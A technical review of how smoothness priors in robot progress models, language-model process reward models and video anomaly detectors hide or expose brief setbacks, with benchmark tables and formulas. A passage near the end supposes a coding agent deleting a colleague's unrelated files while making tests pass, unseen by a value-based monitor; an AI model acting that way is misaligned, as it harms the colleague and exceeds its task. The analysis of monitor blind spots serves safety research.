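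The models make three kinds of error. RoboReward and LRM-8B left their scores unchanged in about three quarters of the comparisons. The scores of most specialised models fluctuated instead, and the median model gave a lower score in a quarter of the cases where the task had advanced. General-purpose models that received the whole video rarely gave a lower score, so they missed most setbacks. Only the first and third errors look like too much smoothness. Some smoothing would probably help the models whose scores fluctuate.

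Detection also depended on the kind of setback. General-purpose models detected dropped objects at well above their usual rate of reporting falls in progress, but rarely detected when a robot put an object in the wrong place. Some specialised models did better on wrong placements, though none caught more than half of them. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like success until someone checks it against the instruction. When a robot knocked over a shelf it had been filling with books, five of nine models lowered their scores and two ended with higher scores than before.

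The same models were much better at judging finished runs. RoboReward had the lowest F1 for falls, 0.07, yet its top-scoring 10% of runs contained about twice as many fully completed runs as a random 10%. A developer selecting good recordings for training can use a score that ignores setbacks along the way, provided the final state reveals them, but a monitor that has to stop the robot needs a score that detects setbacks as they happen.

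### Why a clock passes the usual test

Until recently, the standard check on a progress model was how well its predictions correlated with frame order in videos of successful runs. A model that ignored the video and only output elapsed time would get a perfect correlation of 1.

When models are judged by how well their scores correlate with elapsed time, a model that reports true progress does worse if the run includes a setback. In a 100-step run where progress rises steadily to 0.5, falls to 0.2 when an object slips, and then climbs to 1, the correct scores have a correlation of 0.94 with elapsed time. If the setback is instead a single step at which the correct score falls from 0.5 to 0 and then recovers, the correlation is 0.99. A model that detects this brief event therefore scores slightly lower than one that misses it, but the difference is too small to notice.

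The results from RRM-Bench-1K show how little the two abilities have to do with each other:

| Model | Correlation with frame order | Recall of falls | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| PRIMO-R1 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

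Robometer's development gives another example. Trained on clock labels alone, it had a correlation of 0.93 with frame order in unfamiliar scenes. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues then added a second training task, choosing the better of two runs, and later added failed runs. The correlation barely changed, to 0.95 and then 0.94, but the agreement between final scores and the true ranking of runs, which ranges from −1 to 1, rose from 0.31 to 0.54 and then 0.64. A developer who looked only at frame order would have missed the benefit of adding failed runs.

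### Keeping predictions continuous

In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) made progress labels that can decrease. Their dataset ReSTEP, from October 2026, contains 3,156 recordings of a two-armed robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames showing errors, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Mistakes occur in 263 recordings, and the robot still completes the task in all of these.

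Within each stage the target rises in a straight line, and during a mistake it falls by

$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right)$$

per frame, where α is the rate at which it was rising before, v is the progress already made and L is the length of the mistake in frames. Afterwards it rises more steeply, to reach the end of the stage on time.

The target can fall, but never faster than it rose, and the size of the drop depends on how long the mistake lasts. In the bottle task, the annotated part of a recording averages 581 frames, so progress rises by about 0.0017 per frame. The average mistake lasts 55 frames, just under two seconds, and lowers the target by roughly 0.09. A three-frame mistake lowers it by 0.005, even if the bottle breaks. Capping the rate of decline keeps the labels simple and stops progress from going below zero, but it also builds in a smoothness prior that flattens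 the briefest events most.

Their model, REMORA, assigns a probability to each of 201 progress values. If the image is ambiguous, the distribution can have two peaks, for example one for a bottle in the gripper and one for a bottle that has slipped. REMORA picks the peak closest to its previous estimate:

$$\hat y_t = \arg\min_{z \,\in\, \text{peaks}} |z - \hat y_{t-1}|$$

This rule enforces continuity between predictions without a penalty in the training loss. Wang and colleagues compared it with taking the median of the same distribution, using the same trained network, so the readout was the only difference. They also compared REMORA with SARM, an earlier progress model, which they trained on the same targets. These are the results for the 120 test recordings of the bottle task, 25 of which contain mistakes:

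| Method | Mean error | Rank correlation with the target | Curvature (thousandths) | Curvature error (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA, closest peak | 0.033 | 0.959 | 5.660 | 5.665 |
| REMORA, median | 0.060 | 0.870 | 6.992 | 6.994 |
| SARM | 0.035 | 0.978 | 16.585 | 16.586 |

Enforcing continuity cut the mean error by 45%. In the parcel task, where only one of 196 test recordings contained a mistake, the median was very slightly better. Wang and colleagues conclude that continuity is particularly useful when mistakes make progress ambiguous, because the median can jump as probability shifts between peaks in the distribution.

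The comparison is clean and supports smoothness, but it does not show that continuity helped the model detect the mistakes. Only about 3% of the annotated frames in the bottle task contain a mistake. Even if the median had been wrong by 0.5 on all of them and the closest peak exactly right, that would account for only about 0.016 of the 0.027 improvement. Much of the gain must come from the other frames, including those in which the robot was recovering.

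Choosing the peak closest to the last estimate could also delay the detection of a sudden drop. Suppose the last estimate was 0.60 and a bottle slips. The distribution now has a peak at 0.61 with a probability of 40% and another at 0.20 with 60%. The closest peak is 0.61, so the estimate rises. It will fall only after the upper peak disappears, and if the robot catches the bottle before then, the estimate will never show the slip. This seldom matters when targets fall gradually, because the correct peak stays close to the last estimate.

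The two measures of curvature need some care. Curvature S is the average size of the second difference of the predictions, and curvature error J is the average gap between that second difference and the target's:

$$S = \text{mean}\,|\Delta^2 \hat y_t| \qquad J = \text{mean}\,|\Delta^2 \hat y_t - \Delta^2 \tilde y_t|$$

where ŷ is the prediction and ỹ the target. Wang and colleagues use J to check whether the model changes direction when the target does. In the table, though, J and S are almost identical. The target consists of straight pieces, so its second difference is zero except at a few corners, and the cap on falls keeps those corners shallow. A straight line from 0 to 1 would have a curvature of zero and, by a rough estimate from the dataset's averages, a curvature error of about 0.01 thousandths, hundreds of times better than REMORA's. On this dataset, then, the curvature error mostly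 measures how smooth the predictions are. SARM's predictions had about three times REMORA's curvature, and they still followed the order of the target more closely.

### Comparing the moments before and after a loss

After a cup slips back onto the table, it is easy to say that there is less progress than before, but hard to say how much remains. Nie and colleagues built Event2Reward on such comparisons. They collected about 100,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592. A language model and human annotators then independently marked four kinds of event: progress stalls, progress is lost and regained, progress is lost for good, or nothing further is achieved before the recording ends.

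Clock labels still train the model on successful runs without such events. On the others, it learns only from the relations between moments. If progress is lost for good, each later frame t adds the penalty

$$\big[\max(0,\; p_t - p_a + 0.1)\big]^2$$

where p_a is the score at the reference moment before the loss. Say the cup was at 0.60 when it slipped. A later score of 0.63 costs 0.017, and a score of 0.50 or less costs nothing. Training treats p_a as fixed in this term, so the model has to lower the later score and gets no credit for raising the earlier one. If the robot regains what it lost, the frames in between must score lower than both the moment before and the moment after.

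Nie and colleagues trained five versions of a model from the same checkpoint to find out which part of the training matters. They tested each version on simulated robot-arm runs in which something was lost and never regained. The test checked whether frames from 1.5 seconds after the reference moment to the end of the run scored lower than the reference. They also used each version to train policies on four tasks. The last column below shows the policies' success rate averaged over training.

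| Further training | Later frames scored lower | Range of scores within a run | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock labels only | 41.6% | 0.59 | 19.6% |
| Clock labels, event recordings sampled but relations switched off | 44.9% | 0.58 | 19.1% |
| Clock labels and preferences between whole runs | 48.6% | 0.57 | 19.4% |
| Clock labels and relations | 54.5% | 0.51 | 36.7% |
| Relations only | 58.9% | 0.002 | 8.3% |

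Random scores would get about half of these comparisons right, and a clock would get none. The model with clock labels alone was therefore worse than chance at detecting that an object had fallen and stayed there. Adding relations brought it slightly above chance. The test covers only 46 runs. It also measures lasting losses from 1.5 seconds onwards, so it does not show whether any version would respond to an accident that is over within a few frames.

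The last row shows the risk of measuring order alone. The model trained only on relations ranked the moments best, but all its scores lay between about 0.001 and 0.005. In one failed run it scored 15 of 16 later frames lower than the reference, by amounts too small for any alarm, and almost any policy, to respond to. A constant score satisfies the relations for stalls and for runs without further progress, and its penalty is only 0.01 per comparison when something is lost for good. Without clock labels, nothing pushes the scores apart, so the straight line helps by giving the falls a scale.

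With relations added, the policies' average success almost doubled. The full version of Event2Reward, with a newer base model and much more training data, also improved policies by 18 percentage points across 40 simulated tasks, compared with the task's own reward alone. On real robots, after 30 minutes of training, its policies succeeded in 60% of attempts at three precise insertion tasks, compared with 38% for Robometer and 23% for the task reward alone. On three easier manipulation tasks, the figures were 90%, 82% and 67%. Annotating the extra recordings took about a minute per task. These results compare whole systems and measure only task completion, so a policy that bumped into things before succeeding would score as well as a careful one.

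### A falling score as an alarm

Robometer can also serve as a monitor. It has no separate alarm for accidents, so Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in its progress scores over time, such as a sharp drop, a plateau or an oscillation. A drop can show up between two frames, but a plateau only shows up over several. If a rule uses one window to detect both and averages the scores within it, it will detect a stalled robot more reliably but will also shrink a brief dip.

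They tested this on 100 runs of seven tasks, 70 of which had failed. Half the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills, and the other half were runs that stalled or stopped too early. Robometer's average F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. Its lowest score was 0.58, on towel folding. These scores are for whole runs, so they are not comparable with those for single falls in RRM-Bench-1K. A monitor can flag a failed run without reacting at the moment of failure, since a dropped object often stays in view for the rest of the recording.

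The model's input also limits what it can detect. It takes eight frames at a time, including the first and the current one. Late in a 100-frame run, these frames are about 14 apart, so a one-frame event is always in the input when it is the current frame but usually falls between the sampled frames after that. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that this sampling limits how well Robometer can retain information about particular past events in long tasks. They also point out that it has no access to contact forces and was not trained to predict safety-critical states.

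### Is smoothness to blame?

None of these studies varied a smoothness penalty while holding everything else fixed, so they can't show how many setbacks such a penalty hides. Several comparisons narrow down the possible causes, though.

Clock labels clearly cause some of the errors, and they are the most likely reason Nie and colleagues' first model did worse than chance. But adding relations changed two things at once, giving the model both examples of failure and labels that can fall. The version trained on preferences between whole runs helps separate these effects because it used the same additional recordings. It got 48.6% of the comparisons right, 7 points more than with clock labels alone, while adding relations gave a 13-point improvement. Failure data therefore seems to help somewhat even when the labels don't show where the failure happened, and to help more when they do. With 46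 test runs, exactly how much each change contributed is uncertain.

Zhao and colleagues' results also point to missing failure data, though less clearly than they first appear to. Their dataset contains 124,354 simulated runs, of which 85,969 failed. Their progress label is the share of required steps that are complete and still valid, so it drops as soon as the robot undoes a step. Four existing reward models, including Robometer, were off by 0.25 to 0.34 on average, while a model trained on the new labels was off by 0.09. But that model had also been trained on the tasks and progress scale used in the test. DenseReward, one of the four existing models, had been trained on about 27,000 runs that included artificial failures and was still off by 0.34, so failures from other sources were evidently not enough.

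Coarse grades explain RoboReward's results better than smoothness does. RoboReward can only give whole grades from 1 to 5. If the grades divide the progress scale evenly, each covers 0.2, so a loss of 0.1 has an even chance of leaving the grade unchanged, and a change of 0.01 leaves it unchanged 95% of the time. A finer scale would fix the resulting flat output, but lowering λ would not.

Models also miss some setbacks because the camera doesn't show them clearly. Liang, Lin and colleagues compared videos that showed the decisive detail with videos of the same moments that did not. When the detail was hidden, RynnValue-8B's average F1 score for rises and falls dropped from 0.57 to 0.44, and most other models' scores dropped by less. Additional cameras helped some models. With them, one version of Robo-Dopamine caught 57% of falls instead of 52% and reported fewer false ones. But no model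 did well even with a clear view. Similarly, Tian and colleagues found that human evaluators recognised failures without touch or force signals, so the lack of those signals can't fully explain why the models over-rewarded the failures.

The closest thing to a test of smoothing itself comes from the general-purpose models in RRM-Bench-1K. Liang, Lin and colleagues had each model judge the change between two frames and, in a separate query, score an entire sequence. The weights and training data were the same both times, so missing failure data cannot explain the difference in results. The table converts the published recall and precision into counts for a set of videos with 100 true falls and about 930 rises.

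| Model | Falls caught, two frames | False falls, two frames | Falls caught, whole sequence | False falls, whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 | 73 | 24 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33 | 92 | 24 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38 | 95 | 20 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 46 | 274 | 8 | 16 |

All seven general-purpose models caught fewer falls when they scored the whole sequence than when they judged pairs, but they were right more often when they reported one. Liang, Lin and colleagues suggest that judging pairs exposes local changes, real or spurious, while scoring a sequence smooths them over the video. GPT-6.1 Sol caught a third fewer falls and raised about an eighth as many false alarms, which looks like a good exchange for many purposes. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost five out of six detections. The amount of context changes along with the form of the answer, so the comparison can't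 separate the effects of the two, and a model that has seen the whole video may have good reasons to discount an apparent setback.

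## Language-model reward models that are trained to be consistent from step to step

Developers who score a language model's unfinished answer have to decide what the score means, as they do with an unfinished robot task. It can be a reward for the latest step. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, define this reward as the correctness of the step, including whether it follows from the steps before it. Or the score can be a value, which is the expected final outcome given everything written so far. For problems with a checkable answer, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, write the value as

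$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

where x is the problem and s₁ to s_t are the steps so far. If step 6 contains a sign error and step 7 correctly adds up the wrong numbers, step 7 may earn a good reward, but its value stays low. Researchers use the name process reward model for both kinds of scorer.

### A correct value can jump

The value after a step equals the average of the values that could follow it. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, trains for this property by moving each estimated value towards the next one.

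The rule restricts the average over possible continuations but allows large changes in any one of them. Suppose a solution has a value of 0.9 after step 5, and in one continuation out of ten the language model makes an error at step 6 that lowers the value to 0.1. The value in the other nine must then rise to about 0.989, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.989 ≈ 0.9. A perfectly consistent model's value therefore falls by 0.8 when the error happens and rises by about 0.09 when it doesn't.

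A penalty on any difference between neighbouring scores gives a different result. The table shows a ten-step solution with this error at step 6. The second and third rows use the squared-difference penalty from the 100-step example, with the correct value as the target for every step. In the fourth row, only the last step has a target.

| Model | Steps 1–5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 8 | Step 9 | Step 10 |
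|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal value | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Penalty, last step labelled | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

In the 100-step example, smoothing lowered the scores on both sides of the event. Here it only delays the drop in score, because a language model processes text from left to right. Its score after step 5 is therefore the same for all ten continuations, nine of which go well. An alarm set at 0.5 fires at step 6 in the first two rows and at step 8 in the others. If the solution had ended with the error at step 6, the model with λ = 10 would have scored it 0.83.

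### Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling

Developers usually train a language-model reward model only on its score for the last token (a token is a word or part of a word). Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that the scores before it are mostly noise. Halfway through two responses, ordinary reward models picked the better one only 48 to 60% of the time. His method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), keeps the usual comparison loss on the final score and adds two terms:

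$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - \mathrm{sg}[r_K]\big)^2 \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(r_{k-1} - \mathrm{sg}[r_k]\big)^2$$

Here r_k is the score after token k, and K is the last token. The first term pulls every score towards the final one, and the second pulls each score towards the next.

Here sg stands for stop-gradient, which means training treats the bracketed score as a constant. The smoothness term therefore moves the earlier score towards the later one without pulling the later score back. Nikulkov shows that without the stop-gradient, the term would place each score halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, which produces the slow decline in the last row of the table. With the stop-gradient, the scores match the ideal row. Steps 6 to 9 get the final score of 0.1, and step 5 gets 0.9, the average over all continuations.

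Two lemmas support the method. The first is that the best squared-error prediction of the final score from the first k tokens is the expected final score given those tokens. The second, proved by working backwards from the end, is that if each score is the best prediction of the next, the scores form a martingale and each equals the expected final score.

Both lemmas treat the final score as fixed and let every earlier score vary freely. In a real network, all scores depend on the same weights, so an update that changes one score also changes the others. The lemmas also concern the reward model's own final score. If that score does not reflect an error, training leads the earlier scores not to reflect it either.

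In practice the scores halfway through became much more useful. Across seven base models, TCRM picked the better response at the midpoint 58 to 89% of the time, and its accuracy on complete responses stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary model's. Nikulkov also varied the weight of the smoothness term on its own:

| Smoothness weight | Accuracy on complete responses | Accuracy at the midpoint |
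|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 53.4% |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 61.1% |
| 1 | 91.9% | 75.5% |
| 3 | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 87.3% | 76.7% |

Fairly strong smoothing helped, but too much hurt both measures. The evidence for the stop-gradient is less clear. Nikulkov writes that leaving it out of the lookahead term makes accuracy on complete responses fall faster, but his tables show the opposite. At a weight of 1, accuracy was 72.8% with the stop-gradient and 83.8% without it. Unless the labels in the tables are swapped, the support for using the stop-gradient in that term is only theoretical.

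The trained scores also only approximate the correct values. High scores tend to rise further by the end of a response and low scores to fall further, so the model adjusts its scores too little for the text it has already processed. Nikulkov concludes that the model doesn't use all the information in the text. Too much smoothing would produce the same pattern.

Even so, TCRM can respond sharply to a single error. In one worked solution, the third step reads "2y = 2, so y = 2". The score stayed level through the first two steps, then dropped steeply on the tokens that contained the mistake.

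### Finding the first wrong step

A larger test of this ability comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*. They collected 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions, all written by language models. Human experts marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none. A model has to give the same answer. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a model that flags everything scores zero. (The F1 scores for robot setbacks combined precision and recall, so the two are not comparable.)

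Nikulkov used TCRM to find errors by comparing the score at the end of each step with the score at the end of the previous one, and flagging the step if the change fell below a threshold. He chose the threshold using the easiest problems. A model that smoothed out drops in the score would do badly on this test.

| Model | Labels | Grade school (GSM8K) | Competition (MATH) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
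|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | steps | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | steps | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| TCRM, mathematics data | outcomes | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM | outcomes | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| ImplicitPRM, no reference model | outcomes | 57.7 | 42.6 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 42.8 |
| ABC | outcomes | 38.5 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 24.7 |
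| TCRM, general preference data | outcomes | 30.1 | 24.6 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 23.7 |

ImplicitPRM computes its scores from each token's probability under a trained model, normally relative to a reference model. ABC divides a final score among the tokens according to the network's attention weights. TCRM has the best average of the methods that learn only from outcomes, but its lead is small. One version of ImplicitPRM beats it on the easiest problem set, and another beats it on the hardest.

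The type of training data made a much larger difference, with the two versions of TCRM scoring 21 points apart. The comparison also lacks the most informative baseline, the same model trained on the same mathematics data without the two extra terms. Without it, we know that a model trained for consistency can locate some errors, but not how much the consistency contributed. Step labels helped far more than any of these methods, and so did explicit reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 when Zheng and colleagues simply prompted it to look for the error.

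### TDRM

TDRM uses temporal differences more directly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, start from data in which every step has a label, correct or wrong, and train the score of step t towards

$$\tilde v_t = \text{clamp}_{[0,1]}\big(r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V_{t+n}\big)$$

Here r is the reward for each step, V is the model's own score n steps later, γ is a discount factor, and the clamp limits values to between 0 and 1. Depending on the step's length, the reward is between 1 and 2 for correct steps and between −10 and 0 for wrong ones. By the printed formula, short steps get a reward close to 2 if correct and close to −10 if wrong.

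These rewards are so large that the model's own score hardly affects the target. With n = 1, a correct step's target is at least 1 before clamping, so it is always exactly 1 afterwards. A short wrong step has a target of 0. If the code follows the published formulas, one-step TDRM therefore trains on almost the same labels as the ordinary process reward model it is compared with. With n = 3, the two correct steps before a short wrong step also get a target of 0. Since the model can't predict the error, it learns an average over continuations, roughly the chance that the current step and the next two are all correct. This short-horizon value can still drop sharply at the error.

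TDRM was somewhat smoother than the ordinary model. Its score changed by an average of 0.27 between neighbouring steps, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary model, after adjusting for the similarity of the steps' embeddings. The two models differed most on steps that the ordinary model scored highly. TDRM scored these steps much lower, which leaves less room for its score to fall if an error follows.

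Zhang and colleagues tested TDRM mainly with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N solutions and the reward model picks one. With 1,024 solutions for each of 500 competition problems, TDRM with n = 1 picked a correct solution 58.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the ordinary process reward model, a difference of 11 problems. TDRM with n = 3 scored 56.8%, and a model trained only on final answers scored 54.8%. In tree search, where the reward model chooses between partial solutions, TDRM improved on the model trained only on final answers by up to 23.7%.

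For reinforcement learning, the reward combined an automatic check of the final answer with TDRM's score for the second-to-last step, at a weight of 0.2. All eight language models trained this way did better than with the answer check alone, by 0.1 to 6.5 percentage points on average. With TDRM's score alone, seven of the eight did worse than with the answer check. All these tests count correct final answers, so they don't show whether TDRM can locate a wrong step.

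### Smoothing only where the text is predictable

A third method allows more change where the text takes a surprising turn. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, start from the same averaging rule. If the language model writes the next token with probability P, then

$$r_{\text{before}} = P\, r_{\text{after}} + (1 - P)\, \bar r_{\text{other}}$$

where the last term is the average score after all other possible tokens. With scores between 0 and 1, the change caused by the token can't exceed 1 − P. A token with a probability of 99% can move a correct value by at most 0.01, while a token with a probability of 10% can move it by up to 0.9. A smoothness prior that followed this rule would leave rare, surprising errors alone.

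Zhou and colleagues' loss is only loosely related to the rule. It trains the score at every token towards the label of the whole response, which is 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. A token gets more weight if the neighbouring score already agrees with that label and if the step between the two was probable. As with labels for whole segments, a single fault near the end of a rejected response therefore lowers the scores of the harmless text before it.

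On RewardBench, a test of choosing between complete responses, the method raised average accuracy from 73.0% to 75.8%. Removing the generation probabilities, the part that could spare surprising errors from smoothing, lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, while removing the weighting by neighbouring scores lowered it by 2.3. A plain penalty on absolute differences reached 73.3%, hardly better than no smoothing. The method also improved best-of-N selection by 0.7 and 1.9 points for two language models.

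Zhou and colleagues did not test whether their model detects single errors, but they plotted its scores for one pair of answers about dealing with people who disagree. In the rejected answer, the word "ignore" lowered the score mildly, and "cruel" lowered it more sharply. They interpret this gradual decline as sensitivity to context. They may well be right, since ignoring someone is sometimes good advice, but a monitor that had to react to the first bad word would have had only a small drop in score to detect.

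### What an exact value leaves out

Even a perfect value model can miss a bad step. If the language model makes the error at step 6 in 95% of continuations instead of 10%, the value is already 0.14 at step 5, and the error lowers it by only 0.04. An error the model usually makes therefore causes almost no drop when it happens, although the low value beforehand is a warning.

A harmful step doesn't lower the value if it doesn't affect the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose a coding agent has to make a set of tests pass, and on the way it deletes a colleague's unrelated files. If the chance of passing is 0.9 both before and after the deletion, the correct value doesn't change. Less smoothing would not help, because the value is already correct. The developer has to change the predicted outcome, for example by having someone inspect the files as well as the test results. The value would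 then fall when the agent deletes the files.

Errors that don't change the final answer are common in mathematics. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems, 18.8% for the competition set, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. They argue that this undermines step labels based on the chance of reaching the right answer, especially on hard problems.

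Developers also have to estimate that chance, usually by sampling continuations and counting the successes. With 16 continuations per step, as in the data that Li and colleagues used, the estimate of a true value of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.075. A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 is unmistakable, but a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 is smaller than the standard error of the difference, 0.125. Li and colleagues train their model, BetaPRM, to predict how reliable each score is instead of smoothing this noise away, so that a developer can treat a reliable drop differently from an uncertain one.

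### Final answers are a poor test of error detection

The following table separates results on complete solutions from those on single wrong steps. It includes Reasoning State Propagation, a method from *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Complete solutions or responses | Single wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| TCRM | accuracy about the same as the ordinary model | F1 of 44.9 on ProcessBench |
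| TDRM | up to 2.2 points better in best-of-1,024 | not tested |
| Intra-trajectory consistency | 2.8 points better on RewardBench | not tested |
| BetaPRM | 1.3 to 3.4 points better in best-of-16 | about as good as the ordinary model |
| Reasoning State Propagation | 74.4% in best-of-N | F1 of 65.8 on ProcessBench |

Gan and colleagues link neighbouring steps without penalising the difference between them. Their model estimates the probability p that the reasoning so far contains no unresolved error. For each new step it predicts a chance α that the step breaks valid reasoning and a chance β that it repairs an earlier error:

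$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1 - \alpha_t) + (1 - p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If p is 0.9 and the next step has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0.05, p falls to 0.095 at once. One bad step can therefore bring the scores down, even though they depend on one another.

They trained this model on a mixture of step labels and final outcomes, and then again on outcomes alone. Without the step labels, accuracy in best-of-N selection barely changed, from 74.4% to 74.2%, but F1 on ProcessBench fell from 65.8 to 56.2. Best-of-N selection used only the score after the last step, so the model could lose much of its ability to locate errors and still pick the right solutions. The gains reported for TDRM and intra-trajectory consistency could therefore have come with either better or worse detection of single errors.

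## Anomaly detectors and monitors: how averaging scores hides or reveals an event

A model can score every step correctly and still raise no alarm, because averaging the scores can hide a single bad step. Researchers who build detectors for surveillance video have worked on this problem for years, since a robbery or a crash may last only a few seconds in a long recording. Their models output an anomaly score that rises when something goes wrong. The training labels usually record whether a video contains an incident but not when it happens.

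### A smoothness term and a sparsity term

Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018), in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, trained a detector from labels of this kind. They collected 1,900 recordings with a total length of 128 hours. Half of them showed one of 13 kinds of incident, such as burglary, arson or a road accident. They cut each video into 32 equal segments, and a network gave each segment a score between 0 and 1. The loss compares one anomalous video with one normal video:

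$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \max_i a_i + \max_i n_i\Big) + \lambda_1 \sum_i (a_i - a_{i+1})^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i a_i$$

Here aᵢ and nᵢ are the scores of segment i in the anomalous and the normal video. The first term depends only on the highest score in each video, and it reaches zero when the anomalous video's highest score is 1 and the normal video's is 0. The λ₁ term is the squared-difference penalty also used on learned rewards. It is based on the assumption that scores should vary smoothly because a video is a continuous sequence. The λ₂ term is based on the assumption that incidents are short, so most segments should score close to zero. Both penalties apply only to the anomalous video.

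Both assumptions are needed. The smoothness term alone would be lowest if every segment of the anomalous video had the same score, even if that score was 1. The sparsity term penalises such uniformly high scores. If the two weights are equal and the network can set each score freely, the combined penalty for a video with a peak of 1 is lowest when the segments on either side of the peak score 0.25 and all others score 0. The combined penalty therefore favours one short incident over a long plateau or several scattered spikes.

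Sultani and colleagues set both weights to 0.00008. At that strength the shape above adds about 0.0002 to the loss, while losing the peak would add 1, so the penalty is far too weak to erase an incident that the network detects. The two terms together raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) from 74.4% to 75.4%, but Sultani and colleagues removed both at once, so the effect of smoothness alone is unknown. This AUC is the chance that a random incident frame scores higher than a random normal frame, so a one-minute fight has 60 times the weight of a one-second gunshot.

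Their detector does far more averaging before it computes any score. It extracts features from clips of 16 frames, about half a second each, and averages the features of all the clips in a segment. The average video has 7,247 frames, so a segment lasts about 7.5 seconds and contains 14 clips. An event confined to one clip contributes a fourteenth of the segment's average. In an hour-long video, a segment would last nearly two minutes and the same event would contribute less than half a per cent. Setting λ₁ to zero would not change this averaging.

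### What later detectors kept and dropped

Many later detectors kept both terms. *CLAWS* (2020) justifies them by noting that most events last for a while and that anomalies are rare. The survey *Video Anomaly Detection in 10 Years* (2024) gives the usual reason for smoothing, that successive frames typically have similar anomaly characteristics. *Consistency-based Self-supervised Learning for Temporal Anomaly Localization* (2022) extends this assumption from neighbouring moments to a longer stretch of time. *MTFL* (2024) includes both terms in a detector that combines several timescales.

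The detector in *RoMod* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps both terms and adds more smoothing. It filters the labels it infers for individual clips, penalises squared differences between neighbouring scores, and then filters the final scores. The penalty is meant to keep the scores continuous and reduce the effect of errors in the inferred labels. The loss sums the penalty over the video but averages the fit to the labels, so the same penalty weight smooths a long video more strongly than a short one.

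Kamoona, Gostar and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Instance-Based Video Anomaly Detection using Deep Temporal Encoding-Decoding*, dropped the smoothness term from Sultani's loss and kept the sparsity term. They also replaced each video's maximum score with its mean, because the maximum passes a training signal to only one segment and can make optimisation difficult. Their network reached an AUC of 79.5% with the new loss and 76.4% with Sultani's.

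The mean is an odd choice for short incidents. A perfect score on one segment out of 32 raises the video's mean by only 0.03, so this loss always improves when the network gives high scores to more of the anomalous video. The normal videos limit this, because they contain similar ordinary segments whose scores have to stay low. Kamoona and colleagues' other results also make it hard to attribute the improvement to the mean. When they kept Sultani's loss and changed only the maximum to a mean, the AUC fell to 74.5%. On a different network, Sultani's loss did better than theirs (78.9% against 76.6%).

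Another detector does not use the sparsity term. *A Lightweight Video Anomaly Detection Model with Weak Supervision* (2023) reports that the term worsened performance, and that the average score of anomalous videos rose during training even though the term penalises high scores. The paper concludes that a detector should account for how much of a video is abnormal. It also lists sudden anomalies without enough warning signs as an unsolved problem.

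*Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Li and Xiao, 2026) moved the smoothness penalty to the normal videos. It penalizes the variance of the scores within a normal video to suppress false alarms. This is better than penalizing anomalous videos, because a normal video contains no real event to flatten. The network may still suppress similar-looking spikes in other videos, but only if it cannot distinguish them from spikes in normal ones. On the dataset from 2018, the detector had an AUC of 87.2% and misclassified 0.54% of normal frames, compared with 87.0% and 1.05% for the earlier detector UR-DMU. The two detectors differ in much more than the penalty, so this comparison does not isolate its effect.

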